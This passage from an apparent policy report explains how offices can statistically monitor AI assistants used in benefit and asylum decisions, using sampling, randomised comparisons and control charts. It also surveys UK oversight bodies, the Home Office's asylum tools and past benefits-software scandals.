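An office can check doubtful outputs as well as random ones if it tracks the two groups separately and weights each by its share of all outputs. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) used this approach on medical answers. Experts checked 100 statements that an automated verifier had accepted, without knowing which ones a separate judge had disputed. They found errors in 2 of 89 random statements and 3 of 11 disputed ones. The combined error rate of 5% is too high because disputed statements made up a larger share of the sample than of all accepted statements. After weighting, the estimated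 error rate was 3.2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. Disputed statements were about twelve times as likely to be wrong, so checking them was an efficient way to find errors.

To catch omissions, markers should list the important facts from the original record before they see the assistant's version. This is slower and still depends on the marker's judgement.

Reviewers' judgement can be a bigger problem than the size of the sample. Senior Home Office staff checked the specialists who score asylum decisions and found only 38% of the checks satisfactory in the year to October 2025, according to Tuckett. The department scored 3,040 decisions that year in the units Tuckett examined, so the sampling error in the share it found satisfactory was less than 2 percentage points. But that share was eight points higher than the inspectors' figure, a gap that scoring another 3,000 decisions would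 not have explained.

Appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample of decisions because some claimants may lack the time or help to appeal, and someone who wins asylum has no reason to. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) describes legal scholar Jerry Mashaw's argument that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. Mashaw wanted agencies to monitor their decisions continuously, as part of treating people fairly.

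### Handling some cases without the assistant

If denials rise in the months after an office adopts an assistant, the office can test whether the assistant caused the rise by having a computer pick some incoming cases at random for officials to handle without the assistant. Marking a sample won't show the cause. Because the cases are picked at random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including features that nobody recorded. If the office then grants 50% of claims without the assistant and 47% with it, and the groups are large enough, the assistant is the likely reason for the difference.

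"Large enough" depends on the size of the change. The number of cases needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so the office would detect a real change of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 50% to 47%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2491) / 0.0009, or about 4,350 cases in each group. Detecting a fall half as large would require about four times as many cases.

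The Home Office's pilot of the summary tool was far too small to show reliably whether decisions had drifted. With 334 cases in one group and 95 in the other, and about half of claims succeeding, it could reliably detect only a difference in success rates of about 16 percentage points or more.

Monitoring small groups is even harder. The table assumes that an office splits 8,700 cases equally among the groups, normally grants 50% of the cases in each group, and wants 80% power.

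| Group | Cases with and without the assistant | Smallest fall the office could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| All claimants | 4,350 each | 3 points, to 47% |
| A nationality with 10% of cases | 435 each | 9 points, to 41% |
| A language group with 2% of cases | 87 each | 20 points, to 30% |

If the language group has 174 cases a year, the office would need 50 years to detect a three-point fall. An assistant could seriously disadvantage the group's members for a long time while every official test showed no significant difference. The Home Office's finding of no significant difference for the most common nationality is therefore weak reassurance about that nationality, and none about the rarest ones. Checking every group separately would also produce false alarms, about two if an office tests 40 groups at the usual 5% threshold. An office can check small groups better by running paired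 files, marking every case instead of a sample, and combining several years of results.

Differences between officials can also hide the effect of the assistant. Suppose an office gives it to 50 officials and not to another 50, and individual grant rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. Chance differences between the two groups would hide any effect smaller than five or six points, however many cases each official decided. Magesh and colleagues could not get enough adjudicators to compare different people, so they switched the assistant on and off for each one.

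Officials who switch between working with and without the assistant may carry habits learned from it into the weeks without it, or may have lost the skill to work alone. Either effect would make the two groups of decisions look more alike, so the comparison would understate how far the office's decisions had drifted since it adopted the assistant. To measure these slower effects, the office would have to keep some teams off the assistant for longer, or introduce it to teams at different times in random order.

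When an office withholds the assistant from randomly chosen cases, it does not know which group of claimants is better off until it compares the results. Claimants in the group without the assistant get the procedure that everybody had before, though some could lose a benefit if officials overlook exceptions that the assistant would have found. This may seem unfair, but chance already affects claimants in a similar way when the office assigns their cases to officials who decide differently.

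The objection becomes stronger once there is good evidence that the assistant helps. The office can then withhold it from fewer people. If the office handles only 10% of cases without the assistant, it needs about 2,400 such cases, and about 24,000 cases in all, to detect the same three-point fall. It should also set a rule in advance for stopping the comparison if one group is clearly doing worse.

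One remedy for overreliance, having officials record a decision before they open the assistant, also shows how often the assistant changes a decision, without withholding the assistant from anyone. It does not show how the assistant affects officials who see its answer first.

### Comparing officials with each other

Some offices assign cases by rota or at random. Each official then gets a similar mix of claims, so large differences between their grant rates come mostly from the officials. The office can track these differences to see whether an assistant is making officials' decisions more alike.

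An office that compares the spread of officials' grant rates before and after an assistant is introduced first has to allow for chance. If an official decides 200 claims with an underlying grant rate of 50%, the observed rate will typically differ from that by about 3.5 points by chance. Because variances add, the office can subtract the variance due to chance from the observed variance. If the grant rates of such officials had a standard deviation of 10 points before the assistant was introduced and 7 points afterwards, the real spread between them fell from √(10² − 3.5²), or 9.4 points, to √(7² − 3.5²), or 6.1 points.

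Officials can also converge on a worse answer, so the office should look at the average decision as well as the spread of decisions, and have experts assess some of the cases on which officials used to differ.

Officials choose how much to use the assistant, so an office that simply compares heavy users with light ones could blame the assistant for differences that were already there. In Colorado, the two adjudicators who found the tool most helpful had written weaker questions without it. The comparison requires no experiment, but the office would at least need to know how each official decided before the assistant arrived.

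None of this works if managers give the difficult claims to experienced staff, as many sensibly do, because the grant rates then depend on the claims as much as on the people who decide them.

### Watching for a gradual change

An experiment measures an effect over a fixed period, but drift can start at any time. A control chart follows a figure from week to week and raises an alarm when it has moved further than chance would explain. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum version, which is good at finding small but lasting changes, in 1954. It adds up the excess over the normal level:

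S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ₀ − k)

Here x_t is the figure for week t, such as the percentage of claims denied, and μ₀ is its normal level. The allowance k keeps small excesses from adding to S, and is often set to half the change the office wants to detect. S starts at zero and cannot go below it, so a run of lenient weeks cannot offset later harsh ones. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h.

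Suppose an office decides 400 claims a week and normally denies 40%. It wants to detect a rise of three points, so it sets k at 1.5 and the limit at 8. Each week it subtracts 41.5 from the denial rate and adds the result to a running total.

| Week | Denied (%) | Added to S | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 39 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 42 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 44 | +2.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 43 | +1.5 | 4.5 |
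| 6 | 41 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 44 | +2.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 44 | +2.5 | 9.0 (alarm) |

None of these weeks is remarkable by itself. With 400 claims, the weekly rate typically varies by about 2.4 points (one standard deviation), so a manager looking only for weeks more than two standard deviations above normal would not notice a change until the rate reached almost 45%. The chart detects the change because the rate stays above normal week after week.

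A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection. With the settings above, and if the weeks vary only by chance, the chart would take about six weeks on average to detect a lasting rise of three points, and would raise a false alarm about once every five or six years. An office that ran 20 charts, for different regions and types of claim, would get three or four false alarms a year. Real offices should expect more, because holidays and new staff also cause variation. An office also needs a second chart to detect falls in the denial rate, since an assistant can make officials too lenient.

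A change in the mix of claims can also set off the chart. If more claims come from people who quit, and this raises the expected denial rate from 40% to 44%, the chart would typically raise an alarm in the fourth week even though nobody had treated any claim differently. Replacing μ₀ with the rate expected for each week's mix corrects for this. Hospitals use charts of this kind to monitor surgeons, adjusting for how ill the patients were.

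The adjustment can hide drift if the assistant also influences how officials classify claims. Suppose the office has always denied most disputes about weekends, and the assistant leads adjudicators to record claims like Kowal's as weekend disputes instead of complaints about unsafe work. The expected denial rate then rises along with the actual one, and the chart stays flat. The office should adjust only for facts that were fixed before anyone used the assistant, such as whether the employer reported a layoff.

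An office that reset the normal level, μ₀, to the recent average every three months would absorb a slow drift into its definition of normal and might never get an alarm. The level should change only when a person with authority decides to change it, for a recorded reason such as a new law.

An alarm shows roughly when decisions began to drift, but not why. The office can compare that date with its log of changes to the assistant, then rerun the reference cases on the versions from before and after that date. If the answers are the same, it should look for changes in the staff and the claims.

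### Random review in US benefits

American benefit programmes have reviewed random samples of decisions for decades. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), often called food stamps, has one of the most thorough systems, described in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026). Every month, each state draws a random sample of households that receive benefits. State auditors re-examine the files, interview the households again and collect new information. They work out the correct benefit and record where in the case any error arose and what caused it. In the 2024 financial year, a payment counted as an error if it differed from the correct benefit by more than $56.

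The new interviews make this a stronger check than comparing a decision with the file. If nobody had asked Kowal about the lifts, an auditor would not learn about them from her file but might by talking to her. The method is expensive, so it covers only a sample.

The US Department of Agriculture uses the reviews to estimate each state's payment error rate, the total overpaid or underpaid as a percentage of all benefits. Under a 2025 law, states with a rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits from October 2027, which could exceed a billion dollars a year for some states. States therefore want to correct mistakes before paying benefits, and Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways of choosing what to check. The first uses a risk score to rank cases by how likely they are to contain an error. The second uses a language model to read each file and flag specific discrepancies,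 such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. The third combines the two.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, risk scores alone brought 25 below the threshold, AI flags alone brought 19, and the two combined brought 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both brought a jurisdiction below the threshold, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time.

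These results depend on assumptions about a tool that Chohlas-Wood did not build. In the simulation, the AI flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect, and 80% of its flags are right. A reviewer needs five minutes to check a flag and corrects 80% of the real errors. Without a flag, checking one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. Much of the AI's advantage comes from these figures. Chohlas-Wood varied them and the combination remained cheaper in most jurisdictions, but no pilot has yet shown that a model can achieve them on real files. With AI flags alone, between 14 and 27 jurisdictions fell below the threshold, depending on which errors the model could detect.

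Even if the tool works that well, it can't replace the random sample. It finds only errors that leave a trace in the documents, so it would miss a job that nobody reported. A falling number of flags might mean that officials were making fewer mistakes or that the model had become worse at finding them. The random reviews could show which, because they don't depend on the model. They also supplied the data for the simulation.

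Unemployment insurance has a sample that would cover a case like Kowal's. Besides the quarterly audits of adjudicators' work, the US Department of Labor's Benefit Accuracy Measurement programme has states investigate random samples of both paid and denied claims. A state typically examines about 150 denials a year that were based on how someone left a job. If 15% of them were wrong, the estimate would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. That is enough to reveal a serious problem, but one year's sample would probably miss a slow rise from 15% to 18%.

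### When officials work to the measure

A measure that carries penalties changes what people do. SNAP's payment error rate, which determines a state's penalty, covers only households that receive benefits. States also review a sample of denials, but mistakes there do not raise the rate. A state could therefore lower its rate by refusing households whose income is hard to verify, including some that are eligible. Chohlas-Wood notes that the simulation did not measure wrongful denials or extra demands for documents.

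The payment error rate can also miss applicants who never reach a decision on their income. Daw and colleagues describe a court case about Missouri, where SNAP applicants had to complete an interview but often could not get through to the call centre. In one month of 2023, the state denied half of all applicants because they had not completed the interview. A judge ruled that this violated due process.

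Quality review can go wrong in the same way. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers in the Colorado trial, studied such a program with Cassandra Handan-Nader, David Ames and David Marcus in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019). For nearly 15 years, a team of lawyers at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals reviewed a random 5–10% of judges' draft decisions and could alert a judge to a legal error before the decision went out. Because the drafts were chosen at random, the researchers could compare reviewed and unreviewed decisions among nearly 600,000 cases. Review made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed or how often they won.

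Ho and colleagues traced this to the Board's use of the same reviews to report its accuracy. If the team had flagged more errors, it would have corrected more decisions but made the Board look worse. A benefits office that judged its assistant by how many faults its own reviewers found would create the same incentive. The office could reduce the problem by using separate reviews to produce the official figure and to correct cases, and by having somebody outside the office repeat some of the reviews.

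The Home Office's changes to its quality checks can also make its figures less meaningful. Tuckett reports that it cut its routine sample of asylum decisions from a target of 3.5% to 2%. It also planned to use the label "correct decisions with errors" for decisions that had significant errors but the right outcome, which it had previously called "unsatisfactory". It delayed its figures for 2024–25 while it reviewed its methods and thresholds, which Norris said would make them more transparent. There may be good reasons for each change. But scores from before and after a threshold change aren't comparable, so the department should score one set of decisions under both the old and new rules. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell whether quality changed when the department introduced the summary tool.

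Decisions can also move out of the sample. While the Home Office was clearing its backlog of older claims, it treated many as withdrawn and counted the withdrawals as outcomes. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023* found that withdrawals made up 22% of all decisions since June 2022, and that only one withdrawal had gone through formal quality assurance.

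## Who can inspect, challenge and stop an assistant

An office that finds drift in its own figures can correct it, but it can also ignore the figures, change how it calculates them or stop collecting them. So people outside the office need to see how the assistant affects decisions, and someone needs the power to stop the assistant. In the UK, the bodies best placed to see a pattern across cases mostly cannot order a change. Tribunals and courts can overturn decisions, but they usually see one case at a time.

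### What each body can see and order

The table shows how these powers are divided for a UK asylum claim.

| Body | What it can see | What it can order | Could it notice a pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors and quality teams | Everything the office records | Changes to a decision or to the tool | Yes, if they compare enough cases |
| Claimant on appeal | The refusal and the evidence, but rarely the summary | Nothing, though the tribunal can overturn the refusal | No |
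| Courts | What the parties disclose | A new decision, or an end to an unlawful practice | Seldom |
| Parliamentary ombudsman | The files behind a complaint | Nothing, but it recommends remedies | Sometimes, if similar complaints accumulate |
| National Audit Office | The department's records and data | Nothing, but it reports to Parliament | Yes |
| Borders inspector | Case files, data and staff | Nothing, but it makes recommendations | Yes |
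| Data protection regulator | How the department handles personal data | A halt to unlawful processing, or a fine | Yes, for faults in accuracy or data use |
| Equality regulator | Evidence on the equality duty | Compliance, through the courts if necessary | Yes, for protected groups |
| Parliament | Ministers' answers and committee evidence | A change in the law | Only if somebody supplies the figures |
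| Journalists and campaign groups | Published, requested and leaked material | Nothing | Yes, by pooling cases |

Supervisors have the best view and can act fastest, but in asylum casework it is unclear which of them should act. Tuckett found that staff were unsure who was accountable for quality within the decision-making units, and that several units were not doing the required checks on their own quality reviewers.

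An appeal can expose an error without revealing how many other people it affected. In July 2026 a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, according to a WIRED report that Bot Mutiny summarises. WIRED did not say whether either of the official tools was involved. A ruling like this helps one family, but it does not oblige the department to search its other refusals for the same document. The department can also withdraw a refusal before the hearing, in which case no judge examines what went wrong. Tuckett reports that 74% of the refusals the department's pre-appeal unit withdrew in 2024 involved an incorrect or partly flawed decision.

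Even this check may weaken. Amnesty UK warns that the government's Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny of Home Office decisions, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

The right court case can stop a tool altogether. From 2015 the Home Office used software that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality. Foxglove and a migrants' charity sought judicial review, and in August 2020 the department withdrew the software before the hearing. By then it had been in use for five years, and no judge ruled on whether it was lawful.

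Regulators can act without waiting for a claimant to sue, though they too tend to be late. In March 2024 the ICO issued an enforcement notice because the Home Office had not properly assessed the privacy risks of tracking migrants with GPS tags in a pilot that had already ended. In 2020, years after the Home Office's "hostile environment" policies had begun to harm long-settled Caribbean migrants, the Equality and Human Rights Commission found that the department had breached its equality duty in developing them.

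Bodies that can only make recommendations depend on the department's cooperation. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, found that the time the Home Office took to process applications was a systemic breach. The department accepted some of the IMA's recommendations but rejected others on data and oversight that would have helped outsiders spot future breaches.

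Parliament's strongest tool for this purpose is probably a committee hearing attended by an auditor, because members can ask follow-up questions about figures the auditor has examined. The Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records such a hearing on the asylum system in January 2026, where senior Home Office officials were witnesses and the head of the National Audit Office was present.

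### What the 2026 inquiry obtained

Most of what is publicly known about the live use of the asylum tools comes from Open Rights Group, a campaign group with no legal powers over the Home Office. For its investigation, the MPs Bell Ribeiro-Addy (Labour) and Carla Denyer (Green) sent ministers eleven written questions and two letters between March and August 2026. The group also relied on freedom-of-information requests. Illingworth counts ten and reports that the department refused five because answering would cost too much.

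| Subject | What the Home Office disclosed | What it withheld or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The results of its checks on 203 summaries | How many summaries the tool had produced |
| Instructions | A general description of the tools | The prompt |
| Training | That staff took a general AI course and had training on policy search | Details of the training |
| Impact assessments | That it completed them before the pilots, with redacted copies of those on data protection | The full data protection assessments and the updated equality assessments |
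| Independent audit | That it plans none | When it might consider one |
| Notice to claimants | That it does not tell them | |

The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, and its conclusions are sometimes too strong. For example, it reports that summaries get "no quality assurance" but also describes the department's checks on 203 of them. The answers it collected are still good evidence because they came from the government itself.

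Getting this information took persistence, because a minister has to answer a parliamentary question but can choose which part to address. When asked in March whether anyone had conducted or planned an independent audit, Norris described training, internal testing and a feedback inbox, but did not mention audits. Illingworth quotes the department's later explanation that it was not planning one because the tools were "still in early deployment and iteration".

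This is a weak reason. An audit of software that changes every month goes out of date, but auditors can also examine how the department tests each change. Undiscovered faults are also most likely early in deployment. By October 2026, every asylum decision-maker had had access to the policy search tool for more than a year.

Neither tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms, although departments have had to use the register since 2024. The Home Office says it began developing the tools before registration became mandatory and is completing the records retrospectively. That might excuse a gap during the pilots, but not after the department gave the tools to its whole workforce. Illingworth found entries for summarising tools that courts, prosecutors and school inspectors use, so other public bodies have managed to register theirs.

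In an August letter that Illingworth quotes, Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that the department still did not tell claimants when it had used AI on their claims. The usual justification, that a person makes every decision, is weak if a faulty summary can mislead that person.

The Information Commission, the ICO's successor, is now investigating the Home Office's refusal to tell Open Rights Group what training staff had and how they use the tools. If the group wins, it will get documents, but a ruling on whether the tools handle claimants' data lawfully would need a separate investigation.

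### The borders inspector

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration seems the best-placed outsider, because the inspector's legal remit covers the consistency of decisions, how they are made and whether they comply with discrimination law. It also covers the country information that the Home Office gives its caseworkers, which the policy search tool condenses. Alsherif and Deen want the Independent Advisory Group on Country Information, which already reviews this material for the inspector, to consider how the department uses AI to summarise it. The group's experts could compare the tool's answers with the notes they know well.

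So far the inspector has examined the tools only briefly. Tuckett's 2026 report on asylum casework covers them in one paragraph, which describes AI as "in its infancy" and the policy search tool's effectiveness and reliability as "varied". None of the report's three recommendations concerns AI. The inspectors finished collecting evidence in December 2025, four months before the summary tool went live, and only six of the 252 caseworkers who answered their survey had used it.

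The inspector's survey contains an independent view of the search tool, which 95 respondents had used. Of the 138 caseworkers who gave an opinion on the AI tools they had used, 52% agreed that the tools provided accurate and relevant information and 15% disagreed. In the Home Office's own pilot, 79% were confident in the search tool's accuracy. The two questions differed, and some of the survey answers may concern chatbots that staff were not supposed to use, but the result is a reason to re-examine the search tool's accuracy.

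Inspection is also slow. Tuckett sent the report to the home secretary on 5 March 2026. It came out 16 weeks later, on 25 June, the same day as the Home Office's *Response to an inspection of asylum casework* (2026). By then the summary tool had been in use for two months. The government has committed to publishing inspection reports within eight weeks, not counting periods when Parliament is away. The home secretary can also remove passages for reasons of national security or a person's safety, and cannot be forced to accept a recommendation. Inspectors first recommended a published service standard in 2021, and that recommendation was still open almost five years later.

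In October 2026 the inspector asked Open Rights Group for more information while drawing up the next year's inspection topics. The inspectorate told WIRED that it was aware of concerns about the tools but could not confirm what it was considering. As of late October it had not announced an inspection of the tools. ICIBI's *Current inspections*, the inspectorate's news page, lists a new inspection of the pre-appeal review process. That inspection might find refusals that began with a faulty summary, but it would miss claimants who never appealed.

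The inspectorate's ability to oversee assistants may depend on its budget. David Bolt, Tuckett's predecessor, warned in 2025 that it could no longer afford its agreed staff of 30 and would have to inspect less. The inspectorate is small for a body that oversees the whole immigration system, and its inspectors may not have the skills to test a language model.

### Three earlier failures

The best-known scandals over benefits software are relevant here because they went on for years despite appeals, courts and overseers, although none involved a language-model assistant. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a formula, the Dutch tax authority combined a risk-scoring model with harsh rules, and Michigan's system matched records and issued accusations.

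From 2015 the Australian government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and demanded money back if the result did not match what they had reported. Someone who had worked for half the year and rightly claimed benefits for the rest appeared to have earned income all year. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law did not allow this. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not settle whether the method was lawful, and a royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office. From March 2017 members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government accepted the rulings case by case and did not appeal. Other people kept paying because the tribunal did not publish the rulings.

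A test case ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid sued on behalf of Deanna Amato, and the government conceded in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began and 32 months after the first tribunal ruling. By then the government had collected about A$750 million from some 381,000 people.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters over small errors in their childcare claims and made them repay entire years of benefit. Its risk model, which helped select applications for checking, included whether a parent had Dutch nationality as one indicator. In 2014 the authority stopped payments to about 300 families who used the same childminding agency. The national ombudsman criticised this in 2017 and called for compensation, which the authority did not then pay. An internal lawyer gave similar advice that year, also without effect. The highest administrative court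 upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. The parents' lawyer, two journalists and two members of parliament persisted, and their findings led to a parliamentary inquiry. The government resigned in January 2021, more than six years after the authority stopped those families' payments.

Michigan launched its automated fraud-detection system in October 2013. The system sent questionnaires to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. People often couldn't use their right to appeal because they learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the deadline had passed. The state stopped the fully automated findings in August 2015, four months after workers and a trade union sued in federal court. It reviewed about 22,000 of those findings and found that about 93% did not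 involve fraud. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle another lawsuit.

The checks that failed mostly handled complaints one at a time, so an official who lost could correct that case and carry on as before. The checks that worked pooled cases or forced the government to defend its method in public. An AI assistant's errors could be harder to detect. Robodebt's formula was wrong for the same reason every time, so one good test case was enough to expose it, whereas a summary tool may leave out a different fact in each file. The errors could also be harder for the people affected to notice, because the victims of all three scandals eventually received a demand for money, while an asylum seeker who loses because of a bad summary receives an ordinary refusal.

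### Comparing the practical instruments

Telling claimants about the assistant and giving them the summary is the only measure that uses what they know. Illingworth points out that asylum seekers may correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary of it. If Kowal received the summary of her claim before the decision, she could point out that it left out her text message. If she received it after a refusal, it would help only with an appeal. A notice alone, such as a line on a website saying that the office uses AI, gives her nothing to correct.

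The office could also find patterns by counting corrections. But claimants with lawyers and good English would send most of them, so the counts could not replace a random sample.

Lawyers and journalists can use a public register to find out which tools exist and what to ask for, but it fails if departments leave tools out. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told WIRED that the asylum tools were among 11 high-risk systems her team had found in use across government but not on the UK register. The Dutch register, which opened in 2022, has more than a thousand entries, but it has had gaps too. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only 5% of them in the register. Both countries could improve coverage cheaply by requiring every tool to have an entry before it goes live.

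Contracts can address problems that registers cannot, since a vendor may hold the logs and decide when the model changes. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) reports that the Home Office developed the asylum tools with a contractor, Methods Analytics. The tools use an OpenAI model through a Microsoft service. OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January. If that includes the version behind these tools, the department will have to move them to a different model, and its past error rates will no longer describe what caseworkers are using. A good contract would require advance notice of such a change, a period when the department can run both versions, and access to the logs for outside auditors. Claimants cannot enforce these terms, so they are protected only if the department insists on them.

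Independent audit is the most reliable way to find out whether a tool works, provided the auditor has a legal right to the records. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using and found that only three met its basic requirements. The UK's National Audit Office has similar access to departments and could examine the asylum tools, but neither auditor can switch off a system that fails. If the department or vendor chose and paid the auditor, the audit would be less independent but still better than none.

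An agency should also name one senior official who approves every change to the prompt, model and sources. Canada's directive on automated decisions already makes a senior official in each department responsible for meeting its requirements. Naming one person gives a parliamentary committee somebody to question and makes it harder for the vendor, the managers and the caseworkers to blame each other. A department might pick somebody junior who takes the blame for decisions made higher up, so the official needs the authority to stop the tool.

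Suspension is the most important power for a claimant whose case is still open, and suspending an assistant causes fairly little disruption. If the Home Office switched off its summary tool, caseworkers would go back to reading transcripts without it, as they did before April 2026. The department should decide in advance what triggers a suspension, such as a failure rate above a set level in random checks, because managers with a backlog will otherwise find reasons to wait. An outside body should also be able to order a suspension. The data protection regulator can already do so if the processing is unlawful, but the inspector, who would understand the casework better, cannot.

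Stopping a tool doesn't help people it has already harmed, and reopening their cases takes much more work without good records. Suppose an office produced 20,000 summaries in 16 weeks, then discovered that a faulty prompt had been leaving certain threats out of them. Rereading every transcript at 50 minutes each would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year. If the office could tell from its log that the prompt had been live for only two of those weeks, it could reread just 2,500 transcripts in about 2,100 hours. It could start with the refusals, where the harm is greatest, and promise not to use the review to revoke anyone's status.

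### Cost, security and gaming

Agencies have real reasons to resist disclosure. Answering detailed requests takes staff away from casework. UK law lets a central government department refuse a freedom-of-information request if finding the material would cost more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of work. Giving every claimant a summary would cost more, since some would need a translator and many would write back.

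Publishing a register entry that answers common questions would avoid much of the cost of handling separate requests. Giving claimants notice also looks manageable. If one claimant in five sent a correction and each took a caseworker 30 minutes, corrections would average six minutes per claim, compared with the 23 minutes that the summary tool saved in the pilot. Translation could add a good deal to this, particularly for claimants without a lawyer. An office could limit the expense by sending the summary with the interview record, which claimants and their advisers already check.

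Security claims are harder for outsiders to assess, because the agency holds the evidence. Open Rights Group complains in *New report* that officials routinely cite national security to refuse or redact information about AI in the immigration system. Some secrecy is sensible, because details of how software detects forged documents would help forgers, and technical descriptions might help an attacker get at asylum seekers' interviews, which could endanger their lives. These risks are a reason to limit who sees the material, but inspectors and auditors can still read sensitive records in confidence. The EU's AI Act similarly puts asylum and migration systems in a restricted section of its register. A claimant's own summary contains mainly what the claimant said, so giving it to them should rarely raise a security problem.

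The gaming argument for secrecy is that people who know how a tool works will tailor what they say to it. This is a serious concern for software that selects claims for fraud checks, where knowing the threshold could help someone stay below it. It is much less convincing for a tool that summarises interviews. The law already sets out what claimants have to prove, and knowing that the prompt requires a section on "fear of return" would not give them evidence. Secrecy may not prevent experiments either. Illingworth tried to reconstruct the prompt and ran that version a hundred times. Such a version cannot show how the real tool behaves, which hinders honest critics as much as cheats.

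If part of a prompt might still be open to abuse if published, such as an instruction about which inconsistencies to flag, an agency could withhold it from the public and show it to an independent expert. Australia's royal commission into Robodebt recommended a similar approach. It said agencies should tell people in plain language when they automate decisions, make their business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny, and answer to a body with the power to monitor and audit them.
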